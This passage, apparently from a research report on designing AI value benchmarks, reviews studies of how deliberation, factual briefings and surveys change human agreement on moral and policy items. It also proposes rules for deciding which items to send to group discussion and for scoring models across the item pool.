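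Applying the guidelines to every item brought no significant gain, and average disagreement rose slightly. Chen and Zhang then simulated a targeted approach in which only the top 10% of items on each score got the matching remedy. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly. The remedies reached at most a fifth of the items, so an overall effect would have been hard to detect in a test on 50 items.

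The guidelines also made people significantly less sure of their own ratings on the most disputed word pairs. Chen and Zhang suspect that the guidelines drew attention to meanings people had not considered. A moral guideline could do the same, and on some items that doubt might be justified.

The experiment shows that a few people can write instructions that bring other people's ratings closer together. It doesn't show whether deliberation changed the deliberators' own verdicts, because the people who re-rated the items had not taken part in the discussions. Such instructions are useful when people disagree about what a word means. On a moral item, an instruction such as "acts that harm nobody are acceptable" would also increase agreement, but only by telling respondents what to think.

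### Resolvable and irresolvable disagreement

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested how discussion affected the people who took part in it. They recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks. In one, workers judged whether 40 Amazon reviews, on which five earlier annotators had split 3 to 2, were sarcastic. In the other, they judged whether each of the 40 sentences from the MicroTalk dataset says that a person lived or died in a place. Of these sentences, 25 have a known answer.

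The experiment had four stages, which started an hour apart:

1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone, highlighted the evidence, and predicted whether other people would agree.
2. The system put workers into groups of three with exactly one dissenter, and they explained their labels in a text chat under invented names.
3. They discussed the case again, then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable".
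4. They saw one another's final answers and explained why they thought the dispute had or had not ended.

A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone privately chose the same one of the two labels. After removing groups that had lost too many members, Schaekermann and colleagues analysed 308 of the original 418 disputes. Of these, 206 still had two workers against one, and 102 had one against one because one worker had dropped out.

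In an analysis of 136 groups split two against one, the majority persuaded the dissenter about half the time. The other groups stayed unresolved or moved to the dissenter's answer, so at least about half of these disputes ended in agreement. The payment scheme may have helped, because Schaekermann and colleagues offered a $0.50 bonus for each case on which the whole group gave the expert answer. A value benchmark should pay people the same whether or not they agree.

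Individual workers changed their labels much less often. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the published data in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* and found that workers switched about 11% of sarcasm labels and 8% of sentence labels to the opposite answer, and changed a further 3% in each task to "irresolvable". These figures include some items with too little disagreement to discuss, so the rate on disputed items alone was probably higher.

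### What made disputes harder to resolve

After the discussion, workers chose reasons for the disagreement from a list. Schaekermann and colleagues then used a logistic regression, a model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, to see which reasons were associated with unresolved disputes.

| Factor | Coefficient | Chance of resolution, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group called the case subjective | −2.16 | 10% |
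| Whole group blamed contradictory evidence | −1.48 | 19% |
| Whole group blamed a fuzzy definition | −1.45 | 19% |
| Two against one, instead of one against one | −0.67 | 34% |

The last column converts each coefficient into a probability. For example, a coefficient of −2.16 multiplies the odds by about 0.12, which lowers a 50% probability to about 10%.

Workers gave these reasons only after arguing, so cause and effect are hard to separate. A group that failed to agree might call the case subjective to explain why. Designers would have to collect the reasons before discussion to find out whether they predict which disputes will end. Workers' opinions about the cause also changed during discussion. On the sentence task, 49% expected missing context to cause disagreement before the discussion, and 24% blamed it afterwards.

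Sarcasm disputes were no less likely to be resolved than disputes about the sentences, even though sarcasm has no official definition. Designers therefore shouldn't rule out deliberation for a whole topic just because the topic seems subjective. They need to look at what people disagree about in each item.

Groups whose members wrote similar amounts resolved fewer disputes and were less likely to reach the right answer. Perhaps a worker who understood the rule wrote the most in the successful groups. Moral questions have no answer key, so a moderator still has good reason to give everyone time to contribute.

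In the first stage, workers were poor at predicting whether others would disagree. Schaekermann and colleagues scored these predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of contested and agreed items that workers identified correctly, so guessing gives 50%. Workers reached 61% on the sentences and did no better than chance on sarcasm. They were right more often when they predicted disagreement than when they predicted agreement, but they missed many of the contested items. An item may therefore deserve another look if a respondent predicts disagreement, but the lack of such a prediction is only weak evidence that people agree.

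People can also be too pessimistic about whether a conversation will end in agreement. Niella and Hodges (2020), in *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, had pairs talk briefly face to face and try to agree on how right or wrong an issue was. People who only imagined these conversations expected consensus less often than the pairs reached it. Designers who ask respondents whether an item is worth discussing may therefore leave out some disputes that discussion could have settled.

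### Accuracy when there is a right answer

Schaekermann and colleagues checked accuracy on the 25 sentences with known answers. Workers who discussed a case scored significantly higher on F1 afterward than before. They also outscored two small comparison groups, one of 24 people who reconsidered alone and one of 26 who saw how others had voted but didn't discuss the case. Neither group improved detectably, so the gain seems to have come from exchanging arguments.

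In Khadar and colleagues' recount of 21 of the sentences, accuracy rose only from 47.2% before discussion to 48.9% after. The two results differ partly because Schaekermann and colleagues scored each worker by F1, while Khadar and colleagues counted individual labels. Workers made the same kind of error in about half of all labels, marking a relation where there was none under the official rules. That share fell only from 50.5% to 49.6%. When most workers share an error, discussion can correct them only if a dissenter knows the right answer and can persuade them.

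Better-prepared workers gained much more. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) taught workers the rules and how to recognise a good argument, and removed those who failed a test. They then put pairs of workers who had given different answers into a live chat. On questions about whether someone had lived in a place, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when workers read a single written counterargument, as in MicroTalk. On word puzzles based on the game Codenames, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

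Cicero is strong evidence that discussion can end disputes when there is a right answer. The researchers had checked that each word puzzle had one best answer, and the task about where people had lived had five named rules that workers could cite in an argument. In that task, the researchers attributed 79% of changed answers to a convincing argument, 18% to a better understanding of the task and 3% to settling what a question meant. For the puzzles, the figures were 55%, 17% and 28%.

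On the questions about places, though, each discussion took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds to read and consider a counterargument. Much of the difference came from waiting for a partner to reply. Cicero's early trials, which gave workers little training, also produced many ineffective discussions, so a value benchmark should allow time to explain its terms and procedure before a group meets.

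Experts may not produce a reliable label even when they always agree in the end. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues asked three sleep technologists to identify sleep stages in 1,920 half-minute recordings. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the recordings and met to discuss 30 of those cases. They could declare a case irresolvable but never did. Their final decisions matched the earlier majority vote only moderately (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and one technologist's original answers matched the final decisions barely more than chance (0.02). We can't tell from unanimity alone whether that technologist had been wrong or had given way.

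Three of the 30 cases needed no separate argument because resolving an earlier recording also resolved them. If a value benchmark includes several versions of one scenario, its developers could save money in the same way by having the group discuss one version and then answer the others again in private.

### Moral questions in small groups

The largest experiment on moral questions took place at two public events. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, analysed 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. The Buenos Aires audience judged four scenarios:

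- A brother and sister have consensual, protected sex and keep it secret.
- Parents smother their crying baby so that invading soldiers won't find and kill the whole family.
- A couple choose an abortion in the 20th week of pregnancy, in a country where it is legal and safe.
- Researchers delete an artificial intelligence that has asked them not to.

Each person rated the behaviour from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable) and recorded how certain they were. Groups of three then had up to two minutes to agree on one number, or write an X if they couldn't. In Buenos Aires, everyone also gave a new private rating afterwards.

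The sample sizes behind the published statistics imply that a surprisingly high share of the Buenos Aires debates, about 73%, ended with a shared number. Groups were less likely to agree when their initial ratings were further apart, and more likely to agree when the people with the highest and lowest ratings were unsure and the person in the middle was confident. Navajas and colleagues call confident people in the middle "confident grays". The person in the middle had the most influence on the group's number, which suggests that confident grays acted as mediators.

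Discussion also changed minds. Among people at the extremes, 45.5% changed their ratings afterward, compared with 12.8% in a control group of 98 students who rated the scenarios twice without discussing them. The gap is too large to be due to chance, though the students were younger than the audience and did an unrelated quiz between ratings.

But agreement within groups did not settle the items for the audience as a whole. Private ratings ended up more spread out than before on three of the four scenarios.

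| Scenario | Mean, before → after | Standard deviation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 2.3 → 3.0 | 3.1 → 3.4 |
| Invasion | 4.1 → 4.6 | 3.7 → 3.5 |
| Abortion | 5.0 → 4.7 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| Artificial intelligence | 6.6 → 6.8 | 3.4 → 3.7 |

The two results are consistent because different groups can agree on different numbers. On abortion, a quarter of the numbers that groups agreed on were 1 or lower, and a quarter were 8 or higher. A benchmark that sent this item to only one group might record a clear verdict that another group would reverse. Designers should therefore send an item to several groups, and call it settled only if private answers end up similar across groups.

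The make-up of a group also affects the direction of change. Average ratings became more extreme in 41.1% of debates and more moderate in 42.5%. Navajas and colleagues give the example of a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10. Its average is 6.3, but the person in the middle gave a 9, so a compromise led by that person makes the average more extreme.

Some small groups will contain no disagreement. If the public splits evenly on a yes/no item, all members will be on the same side in one in four random groups of three, and in about 1 in 256 groups of nine. *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers* (2025) offers a way to check whether such groups become more extreme. A group counts as like-minded if all its members start on the same side of the scale, and the effect can then be measured by how far each person's private rating moves towards the nearer end.

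*The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* (2025) also found convergence within groups on moral dilemmas, with members' private ratings varying significantly less after deliberation than before. Convergence in private ratings is better evidence of real persuasion than a number the group agrees on, because nobody had to defend a private rating in front of the group. But it doesn't show that separate groups would converge on the same answer.

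Agreement can be harder to reach on policy questions where the participants have a stake. *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments* describes dialogues between stakeholders in a publicly funded health system. Participants received a sheet of moral arguments in advance, discussed several policy options and placed stickers on a scale to show their views. The organisers found it difficult to get them to develop common moral ground and did not press people with opposing views to agree. A value benchmark could still use a similar sheet of arguments.

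### A language model as discussion partner

Live discussion needs several people available at once, and Schaekermann and colleagues lost 26% of their groups because members dropped out. Khadar and colleagues replaced the other people with a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, that questioned one annotator at a time. They told it to ask for evidence and possible counter-evidence, to use no outside knowledge, and to let the annotator decide. Each of the 133 participants labelled one review and one sentence from Schaekermann and colleagues' data, discussed both with the model, and then labelled them again.

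Accuracy on the sentences with known answers rose from 53.5% to 64.8%. The conversations changed 24% of all sentence labels, compared with 8% in the earlier human discussions. On sarcasm, they changed 6% of labels, compared with 11% in the human discussions, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. "No" was the right answer for about 63% of the labels in this test, so always answering "no" would have scored almost as well as the participants did after their conversations. The improvement came entirely from more people correctly answering "no". The model sometimes misled participants by telling them that a relation had to be stated explicitly, which would also have pushed them towards "no". Khadar and colleagues call such cases rare, but the test can't fully separate better reasoning from a general push towards "no".

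The model also made people more confident. The share of labels that participants felt very sure about rose from 57.5% to 85.3%, and confidence also rose on the sarcasm task, which had no answer key. The model's most common type of message approved the participant's label. One participant said the model's grasp of the argument suggested that other people would understand it too. Others complained that the model was an echo chamber, or that it wouldn't accept their view. On a moral question, echoing participants or resisting their views could bias the label.

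Claude 3 Haiku is an old, small model. Newer ones would probably follow the instructions better, but they could still steer people, perhaps more persuasively. In an experiment on gun regulation based on mental health, *Beyond argumentation* found that a chatbot prompting people to explain their supporting arguments moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing did. Moderation may be welcome in a public debate, but there is no reason to prefer moderate answers in a value benchmark.

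Having participants discuss items with a model instead of other people reduces coordination more than working time. Khadar and colleagues' participants spent about 15 minutes labelling and discussing two items, while Schaekermann and colleagues' workers spent about an hour on ten, not all of which needed discussion. One-to-one questioning could still be a useful step between a survey and a group discussion, because it can reveal why someone gave an answer. Before using the resulting labels, designers should give half the participants a plain writing task with the same questions to check whether the model moves answers in one direction.

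### When a divided item needs something else

Suppose a survey asks whether it is acceptable for an employer to read an employee's emails. People may disagree because they imagine different situations, in which case the item needs more context, or because they weigh privacy differently, in which case the benchmark should record the split. They may also read the question differently, with some taking "acceptable" to mean legal and others taking it to mean fair, in which case the designers need a clearer question. Finally, some may believe that monitoring prevents a lot of fraud while others believe it prevents almost none, in which case a balanced briefing might change their answers.

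A group could discover any of these causes, much as medical panels separate "real" from "artifactual" disagreement. But if the cause is a missing word, a few written explanations would reveal it with much less effort. A group given an ambiguous item may also agree on an interpretation that nobody outside the group has heard, and its verdict will then look like a change of moral opinion. For this reason, Chen and Zhang address ambiguity before disagreement. They repeat the procedure because an item that was too unclear to discuss may become suitable once it has more context.

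Deliberation can still be worthwhile even if nobody ends up agreeing, because the answers are better informed. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) similarly argues that deliberation should be judged by its effect on knowledge and reasoning, not by how satisfied the participants are. On this view, a 50/50 split among people who have heard the other side is a better label than the same split among people who haven't.

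The reply is sound in principle, but designers have to show that people are better informed. Confidence is poor evidence of this, because people in the Buenos Aires experiment became more confident after two minutes of talk without any briefing, even in groups that failed to agree. Designers could instead ask factual questions before and after the discussion, or have people state the strongest argument against their own view. A second survey some weeks later would show whether people stand by their answers.

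Part of the benefit may also come from the briefing alone, as responses to KFF's question about foreign aid suggest. To find out what discussion adds, designers should give another sample the same briefing without a meeting. If both samples give similar answers, designers can use briefed surveys for items of that kind and reserve discussion groups for other items.

### A routing rule

To apply such a rule, the survey has to collect more than a single answer. On each flagged item, a sample of respondents should mark a range of acceptable ratings, explain their view in a sentence, and state anything their answer depends on. The team then takes the following steps in order:

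1. **Missing context.** If many respondents mark wide ranges or name the same missing detail, add the detail and survey new people. If different details lead to different answers, split the item.
2. **Unclear wording.** If ranges are narrow but the explanations use a key word in different senses, define the word and survey again. The definition must not favour either moral position.
3. **Disputed or unknown facts.** If the explanations rely on conflicting or mistaken factual claims, give a balanced briefing to a random half of a new sample. If the briefed half answers differently, send the item to several groups with the same briefing.
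4. **Different priorities.** If people understand the item in the same way and accept the same facts, record the split. Send the item to deliberation only if the explanations show that people haven't considered the other side's main arguments, or if the benchmark specifically needs considered answers.
5. **After deliberation.** Record everyone's private answers, even if they are still split.

Two people who haven't seen the survey results should sort the explanations independently, since a team could otherwise dismiss an inconvenient moral dispute as bad wording. If they can't agree on the cause, the item should go to a group, where a moderator can ask people what they had in mind. Nobody has tested this whole sequence on moral items, so a team should first try it on perhaps 30 items and send all of them to deliberation as well, to see how often the cheaper remedies would have been enough.

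## When does survey agreement hide an item that needs deliberation?

Triage assumes that if most people give an answer in a survey, they would keep it after deliberation. In the published results, deliberation rarely reverses a clear majority. But organisers choose issues because people disagree about them, so these results include almost no items that would meet an 80% threshold for high consensus. The results also give reason for caution, because agreement among members of one political party sometimes collapsed after they talked with members of the other.

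The evidence comes mostly from deliberative polls on public policy and from medical panels, so it applies to moral questions only by analogy.

### How agreement can be shallow

People may agree because they share a factual mistake, as many of KFF's respondents did about the cost of foreign aid. Such mistakes are common. Siu reports in *Deliberative Polling on Immigration* that only 20.5% of the voters at America in One Room knew beforehand that about 10 million undocumented immigrants live in the United States, compared with 74.0% by the end of the weekend. These errors distort a label most when they are in the same direction, since overestimates and underestimates may cancel each other out.

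People also answer questions they have never thought about. If they choose at random, their answers split roughly evenly and the flagging rule catches the item. But respondents with no view may instead pick whatever sounds normal, keeps things as they are or comes first on the list, and the survey then shows agreement. Designers can check for this by reversing the wording for a random half of respondents. Suppose 85% of one half agree that an act is acceptable, and 60% of the other half agree that the same act is wrong. At least 45% of people would then agree with both statements, so the 85% is little evidence that people share a view about the act.

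Finally, people can share a first reaction that weakens when they have to defend it. The scenario about the brother and sister in Buenos Aires is a mild example. After two minutes of discussion, people condemned the siblings slightly less on average, and their judgments varied more. Two minutes is too short to show the effect of a long discussion.

### The New Haven experiment

The best test of whether familiarity matters is a randomized experiment reported in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010). Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues built it into a March 2002 deliberative poll of 132 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns. The residents discussed whether to expand the regional airport and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses.

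Everyone received briefing materials on both issues before the weekend. Half of the 16 discussion groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport first and the other half discussed revenue sharing first, and then they swapped. All participants answered the same questions at the start, after the first session and at the end. After the first session, each half had discussed only one issue, so comparing their answers at that point shows the effect of discussion apart from the briefing materials.

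The scores run from −1 to 1. A positive airport score means a preference for expanding the service over ending it. A positive revenue-sharing score means a preference for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over letting each town keep its own revenue.

| | Start | After first session | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, all participants | 0.540 | 0.415 | 0.434 |
| Revenue sharing, groups that discussed it first | −0.153 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
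| Revenue sharing, groups that discussed it second | −0.074 | −0.086 | 0.232 |

On revenue sharing, each half changed sides only after discussing the issue. Opinion on the airport moved much less. The groups that had just discussed the airport shifted by 0.168 and the others by 0.085, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Farrar and colleagues think opinions on airport expansion changed less than opinions on revenue sharing because people already knew the arguments about the airport. In the previous year, the region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Participants also learned more about revenue sharing, with correct answers to factual questions rising from 25% to 60%, compared with 39% to 54% for the airport.

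With only two issues, other explanations are possible. Opinion on the airport also started with a clear lean, whereas opinion on revenue sharing started close to neutral, so a flagging rule would probably have sent revenue sharing to deliberation anyway. The experiment therefore shows that opinion on an unfamiliar issue can move a long way, but not that opinion on a high-consensus item can. Stable opinion doesn't prove that people are well informed, either. Farrar and colleagues point out that if public debate on a familiar issue has been poor, people may be stuck far from the view they would hold with full information, and a weekend may be too short to change their minds.

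Familiarity is still easy to measure. Designers could count news articles on the topic, as Farrar and colleagues did, or ask respondents whether they had thought about the question before.

Rankings are another clue. The New Haven participants ranked the options on each issue, and the researchers calculated how many rankings fitted a common line. The revenue-sharing options, for example, run from no sharing to compulsory sharing. A person fits that line if they like options less the further those options are from their favourite. The share who fitted rose from 52% to 80% on revenue sharing, but only from 77% to 81% on the airport.

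The starting figures are less different than they look, because revenue sharing had four options and the airport had three. Random rankings fit a given line about 33% of the time with four options and 67% with three. Both issues therefore began somewhat above chance, and discussion gave people's views on revenue sharing much more structure. A benchmark that asks for rankings could treat a score close to chance as a sign that people haven't formed a view, if it adjusts for the number of options.

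### Counting reversals in America in One Room

America in One Room covered many more issues. Its 523 participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after deliberating. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part, and their ratings changed very little.

Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022) and Siu's figures together give average ratings before and after deliberation for 34 of the proposals. In the table, an initial lean is clear if the average before deliberation was at most 4 or at least 6.

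| Starting position | Proposals | Average crossed the midpoint | Typical shift (mean, in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lean | 22 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Near the middle | 12 | 6 | 1.11 |

A federal minimum wage of $15 an hour was the only proposal that began with a clear lean and changed sides, falling from 6.0 to 4.6. Among the proposals that started near the middle, "baby bonds", a government-funded bond for every child, changed the most, falling from 5.1 to 2.5.

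Part of the contrast arises because an item near the midpoint doesn't have to move far to cross it, but those items also moved further on average. On 16 of the 22 proposals with a clear lean, deliberation moved the average further from the midpoint, so it usually strengthened the existing view. A statement of values followed the same pattern at a later event in the series. Support for "Making sure everyone who wants to vote can do so" rose from 75% to 91%, according to NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

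An average can cross the midpoint without any majority changing, so the share of participants in favour is a better test of whether the majority view changed. *America in One Room*, a summary by Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy, which helped to organise the event, lists 13 proposals that more than half of participants favoured before deliberating. Only the minimum wage proposal lost its majority, with support dropping from 54% to 39%. All 11 proposals that started with at least 55% support kept their majorities.

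These counts support triage, but only for moderate majorities. Only one of the 13 proposals, access to health insurance for people with pre-existing conditions, began with at least 80% support, and its support rose from 90% to 97%. A single item can't show whether labels above that threshold are safe to accept without deliberation. Even for the 22 proposals with a clear lean, one reversal is consistent with a true reversal rate anywhere from almost zero to about 23%. The proposals also aren't a random sample, since the organisers chose issues that mattered in the coming election.

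A label can also become badly outdated even when the majority answer stays the same. Support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 60% to 80%, so a benchmark that scores models against the share of people giving each answer would have been off by 20 percentage points. For such benchmarks, agreement on the majority answer is a poor guide to whether deliberation matters.

### Newer data from DeliberationBench

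The polls behind *DeliberationBench* date from 2019 to 2023. Hewitt and colleagues plot the change on each proposal but do not print the averages, so a benchmark team would need their released data to make the same count.

Their experiment also suggests a way to screen items without running a full deliberative poll. They had 4,088 people each talk to one of six chatbots, for about ten minutes on average. Some discussed a set of proposals and the rest discussed travel. Among people who discussed the proposals, the average shift in opinion on each proposal tended to match the shift in the original deliberative poll. The travel group showed no such pattern.

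If a ten-minute conversation noticeably changes answers on a high-consensus item, that item may therefore be worth sending to a group for deliberation. This test is indirect, because the association covers all the proposals and nobody has checked it on the near-unanimous ones separately. Conversations with chatbots also moved people's opinions slightly further apart, whereas deliberation brought them closer together.

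The conversations moved individual answers by 1.30 points on average on questions about how chatbots should behave, and by 0.94 points on questions about American politics. That fits the New Haven finding, since fewer people will have thought about whether a chatbot should cite local media. But people answer unfamiliar questions less consistently, which would produce larger differences even if nobody had been persuaded.

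### Agreement within one party

Results for the whole sample hide much larger changes within each party. The Center's summary gives these shares in favour:

| Proposal | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 66% | 34% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act (the 2010 health insurance law) | Republicans | 68% | 48% |
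| Enrol everyone in a more generous Medicare (public health insurance) | Democrats | 70% | 56% |
| Pay public university tuition for students who can't afford it | Democrats | 72% | 61% |

Among Republicans, three majorities disappeared, including one of almost 80%. The summary highlights dramatic changes, so these rows are not typical. Among Democrats, for example, support for letting people stay if they were brought to the country illegally as children grew from 89% to 95%.

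In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) argue that partisans often form their views after hearing only one side. When they have to discuss the other side's arguments seriously, many shift their views. On this account, members of a party may agree almost unanimously because they haven't heard the opposing arguments.

Even Republicans who had given the return proposal the top score of 10 rated it 6.6 on average after deliberating. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a person at the top of a scale can only move down. But Fishkin and colleagues found that most of the shifts on immigration were still statistically significant when compared with the control group. A strong survey answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the person would keep it after deliberation.

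Survey agreement can hide a contested item, which is a serious problem for a benchmark with a narrow pool of respondents. Suppose a team surveyed only Republicans, 25 per item. An item with 79% agreement among Republicans would reach the 80% threshold, and so skip deliberation, more than half the time. In the full sample, only 45% supported the return proposal, so the same rule would almost certainly have flagged it for deliberation. For moral questions, the equivalent might be a survey drawn from one country or one religious community.

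### Medical panels with and without a meeting

Medical panels provide item-level data on a much larger scale. In *Panellist consistency in the assessment of medical appropriateness*, McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996) studied 12 Dutch heart specialists who used a version of the RAND/UCLA method. The specialists compared three pairs of treatments for each of 1,084 types of patient. They rated every comparison at home and again about six weeks later at a two-day meeting.

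The panel's first ratings clearly favoured one side in 2,093 comparisons. After the meeting, none of these had switched sides, and 65 (3%) had become equivocal. Of the 1,159 comparisons that were equivocal at first, 261 (23%) had become definite.

Individual specialists on the panel changed between 3.5% and 17.9% of their ratings by at least three points on the nine-point scale. Most of these changes did not alter the panel's verdict, which is a good reason to base a label on many people's ratings.

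The 3% figure is encouraging, but it probably understates how much full deliberation would change. The discussion centred on disputed patients, so the specialists re-rated the agreed ones without examining them closely. All 12 were also surgeons or cardiologists who treated these patients, so they would have been unlikely to challenge any mistaken belief shared by the whole profession.

Washington and colleagues, in the journal *Medical Care*, tested whether panels need to meet. For heart procedures and for hysterectomy, they ran three panels in person and one entirely by mail, then compared the results using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

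| Question | Kappa, mail against in person |
|---|---|
| Is the heart procedure inappropriate? | 0.57 |
| Is the hysterectomy inappropriate? | 0.70 |
| Is the heart procedure necessary? | 0.76 |

The mail and in-person results directly conflicted, with one rating a hysterectomy appropriate and the other inappropriate, in only 3 of 636 cases, and there were no such conflicts over heart procedures. The two sets of results agreed about as well as repeated runs of the process usually do, so holding a meeting seems to matter little more than choosing different panellists.

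For benchmarks, this result is most relevant to the choice between holding a meeting and surveying people who have been briefed. RAND/UCLA panellists are experts who have normally read up on the evidence, whereas a member of the public may answer a moral question in ten seconds without preparation. The study suggests that informed people can often do without a discussion, but it can't show whether the public can do without a briefing.

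### Estimating what people would think if they knew more

If missing information is the main danger, designers can look for it directly. Political scientists such as Scott Althaus and Martin Gilens, whose work Farrar and colleagues cite, have used survey data to study how political knowledge affects opinion. The method can be adapted to a benchmark item in three steps:

1. Ask people the item, a short factual quiz, and questions about their background.
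2. Fit a statistical model that predicts each person's answer from their quiz score and background, letting the effect of knowledge differ between groups.
3. Give everyone full marks in the model, leave their backgrounds unchanged, and recalculate the share giving each answer.

The estimated effect of information is the difference between the actual share and the recalculated one. Step 2 lets this effect vary by group because the same fact can matter much more to some groups than to others.

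Suppose the item is whether it is wrong for a charity to spend 30% of its income on staff and offices. The quiz covers what that money pays for and how much similar charities spend, and is scored from 0 to 1. All the numbers are invented.

| | Regular donors (40% of sample) | Everyone else (60%) | Whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Predicted share answering "wrong" | 0.95 − 0.40 × score | 0.90 − 0.10 × score | – |
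| Result at actual scores | 79% | 88% | 84% |
| Result at full marks | 55% | 80% | 70% |

With 84% agreement, the item passes as high-consensus. The model predicts that agreement would fall to 70% if respondents had full knowledge, which is below the 80% threshold, so the designers should treat the item as potentially fact-sensitive. Most people would still answer "wrong", but by a smaller majority than in the survey.

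The main objection is that the model may be picking up other traits of knowledgeable people rather than the effect of knowledge. For instance, many people with high quiz scores might work for charities and accept overheads because they include their own wages. Teaching other people the same facts wouldn't give them the same financial stake. Designers can include occupation in the model, but they can't measure everything that makes someone both well informed and more tolerant of overheads. Conversely, if the best-informed people are the most loyal to a party or cause, their loyalty may hide an effect that the facts would have on everyone else.

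If hardly anyone gets full marks, the prediction also has a statistical problem, because it assumes that the pattern among people with low and middling scores continues all the way up.

The New Haven experiment avoids the main objection because it randomized which issue participants discussed first. By the middle questionnaire, those who had discussed revenue sharing had gained 40 percentage points on the factual questions about it, compared with 6 for the others, and they were the only group whose opinions had changed. Prior interest in the subject can't explain that difference. But the discussion gave people arguments and other people's experiences as well as facts, so even this result doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge.

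### Showing half the respondents a short brief

Designers can test the effect of facts more directly with a randomized brief. They write a few sentences of relevant facts, show them to a random half of a new sample, and ask everyone the item once. Random assignment should make the two halves alike in everything else.

In the charity example, if 84% of the unbriefed half and 71% of the briefed half answer "wrong", the model was roughly right and the item is fact-sensitive. If 83% of the briefed half answer "wrong" instead, the model's prediction probably reflected differences between people.

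KFF's poll on foreign aid used a simpler design, asking the same respondents before and after they heard the true figure. Some may have taken the correction as a hint about the answer the interviewer wanted, which people who answer only once have less reason to do. The half not given the fact can read an unrelated brief of the same length, since stopping to read might itself make people more careful. People who disagree about the item should check the brief's wording, because the choice of which true fact to present can still favor one side.

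To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 84% to 74%, these tests need about 260 people in each half. Detecting a five-point drop takes about 940 in each half. Even with the smaller sample, testing all 800 high-consensus items in the earlier invented benchmark would require more than 400,000 answers, compared with 25,000 to survey the whole pool, so designers can realistically test only a shortlist. Testing 40 items would take about 21,000 answers, and chance alone would produce about two false alarms if none of the briefs had any effect.

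An item may still need deliberation even if reading a brief doesn't change people's answers. In New Haven, the groups that discussed revenue sharing second had received the briefing materials well before the weekend, but their opinions didn't change until they discussed the issue. Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment as part of their evidence that information alone changes opinion little or not at all.

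That conclusion seems too strong. On the middle questionnaire, those participants got only 34% of the factual questions on revenue sharing right, up from 27%. Many may not have read the materials or may have forgotten them. KFF's respondents heard one relevant number moments before they answered again, and their answers changed sharply. A quick factual question after the brief would show whether people took it in. If they did and their answers still don't change, their disagreement or agreement probably doesn't depend on the facts in the brief, though a discussion might still raise something else.

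Answers also change for no particular reason, and designers should know by how much. *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness*, a study of treatments for back and neck pain, shows a useful way to measure this. Panellists rated the treatments at home and then again at a meeting where they heard presentations on patients' preferences and costs. The researchers compared the new home ratings with final ratings from earlier panels to see how stable the ratings were. They then separated the changes that panellists attributed to the presentations from other changes. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so a benchmark should use such explanations to supplement a randomized comparison.

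### Asking which answers depend on a fact

To draw up the shortlist, designers can ask several subject experts with different views to review the high-consensus items. For each item, the experts name any fact that might change people's answers and say what they think most people believe about it. The designers then ask a small sample of people about these facts. An item belongs on the shortlist if many people get the fact wrong in the same direction, as KFF's respondents did about foreign aid.

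Experts can easily pick the wrong fact. At America in One Room, the share of participants who knew what the Affordable Care Act allows rose only from 57% to 60%, but support for repealing the law fell from 35% to 25%, so that quiz question didn't capture what changed their minds. Learning a fact about a topic also needn't affect every opinion on it. Far more participants learned how many undocumented immigrants live in the country, but the average rating for making employers check workers' immigration status barely moved, from 7.4 to 7.5.

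For this reason, the experts' list should only decide which items get a randomized brief. If the brief changes the answers, the designers can send the item to a group for deliberation or, where the facts are simple and undisputed, add those facts to the question and survey new people. The list should also include unfamiliar items, even if no expert can name a decisive fact, because opinions on revenue sharing changed only when people discussed it. These checks will still miss some shallow agreement, especially where experts and respondents share a blind spot, and the designers can estimate how much only with an audit sample.

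## Does the selection tilt the benchmark toward hard cases?

It does if the designers publish or score only the items that went to deliberation. Scoring the whole item pool removes that tilt, but two other distortions remain. The selection can mislead in these ways:

- A benchmark that consists only of deliberated items contains far more disputes than the pool it came from.
- A benchmark that scores every item compares models with survey labels on easy items and with deliberated labels on hard ones.
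- Some items look divided in the survey only by chance, and they drift back toward agreement when anyone asks again. This drift can pass for an effect of deliberation.

### How the mix of items can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A matches the human label on 60% of contested items and 90% of high-consensus items, while model B matches it on 70% and 80%. If a fifth of the pool is contested, their overall scores are:

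A: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 90 = 84

B: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 80 = 78

A leads B by 84 to 78 on the whole pool, but B leads by 70 to 60 on the contested items. Both rankings are correct. However, a team that publishes only its 200 deliberated items and calls the result "agreement with human values" will tell users to pick B, even though A matches people more often across the pool.

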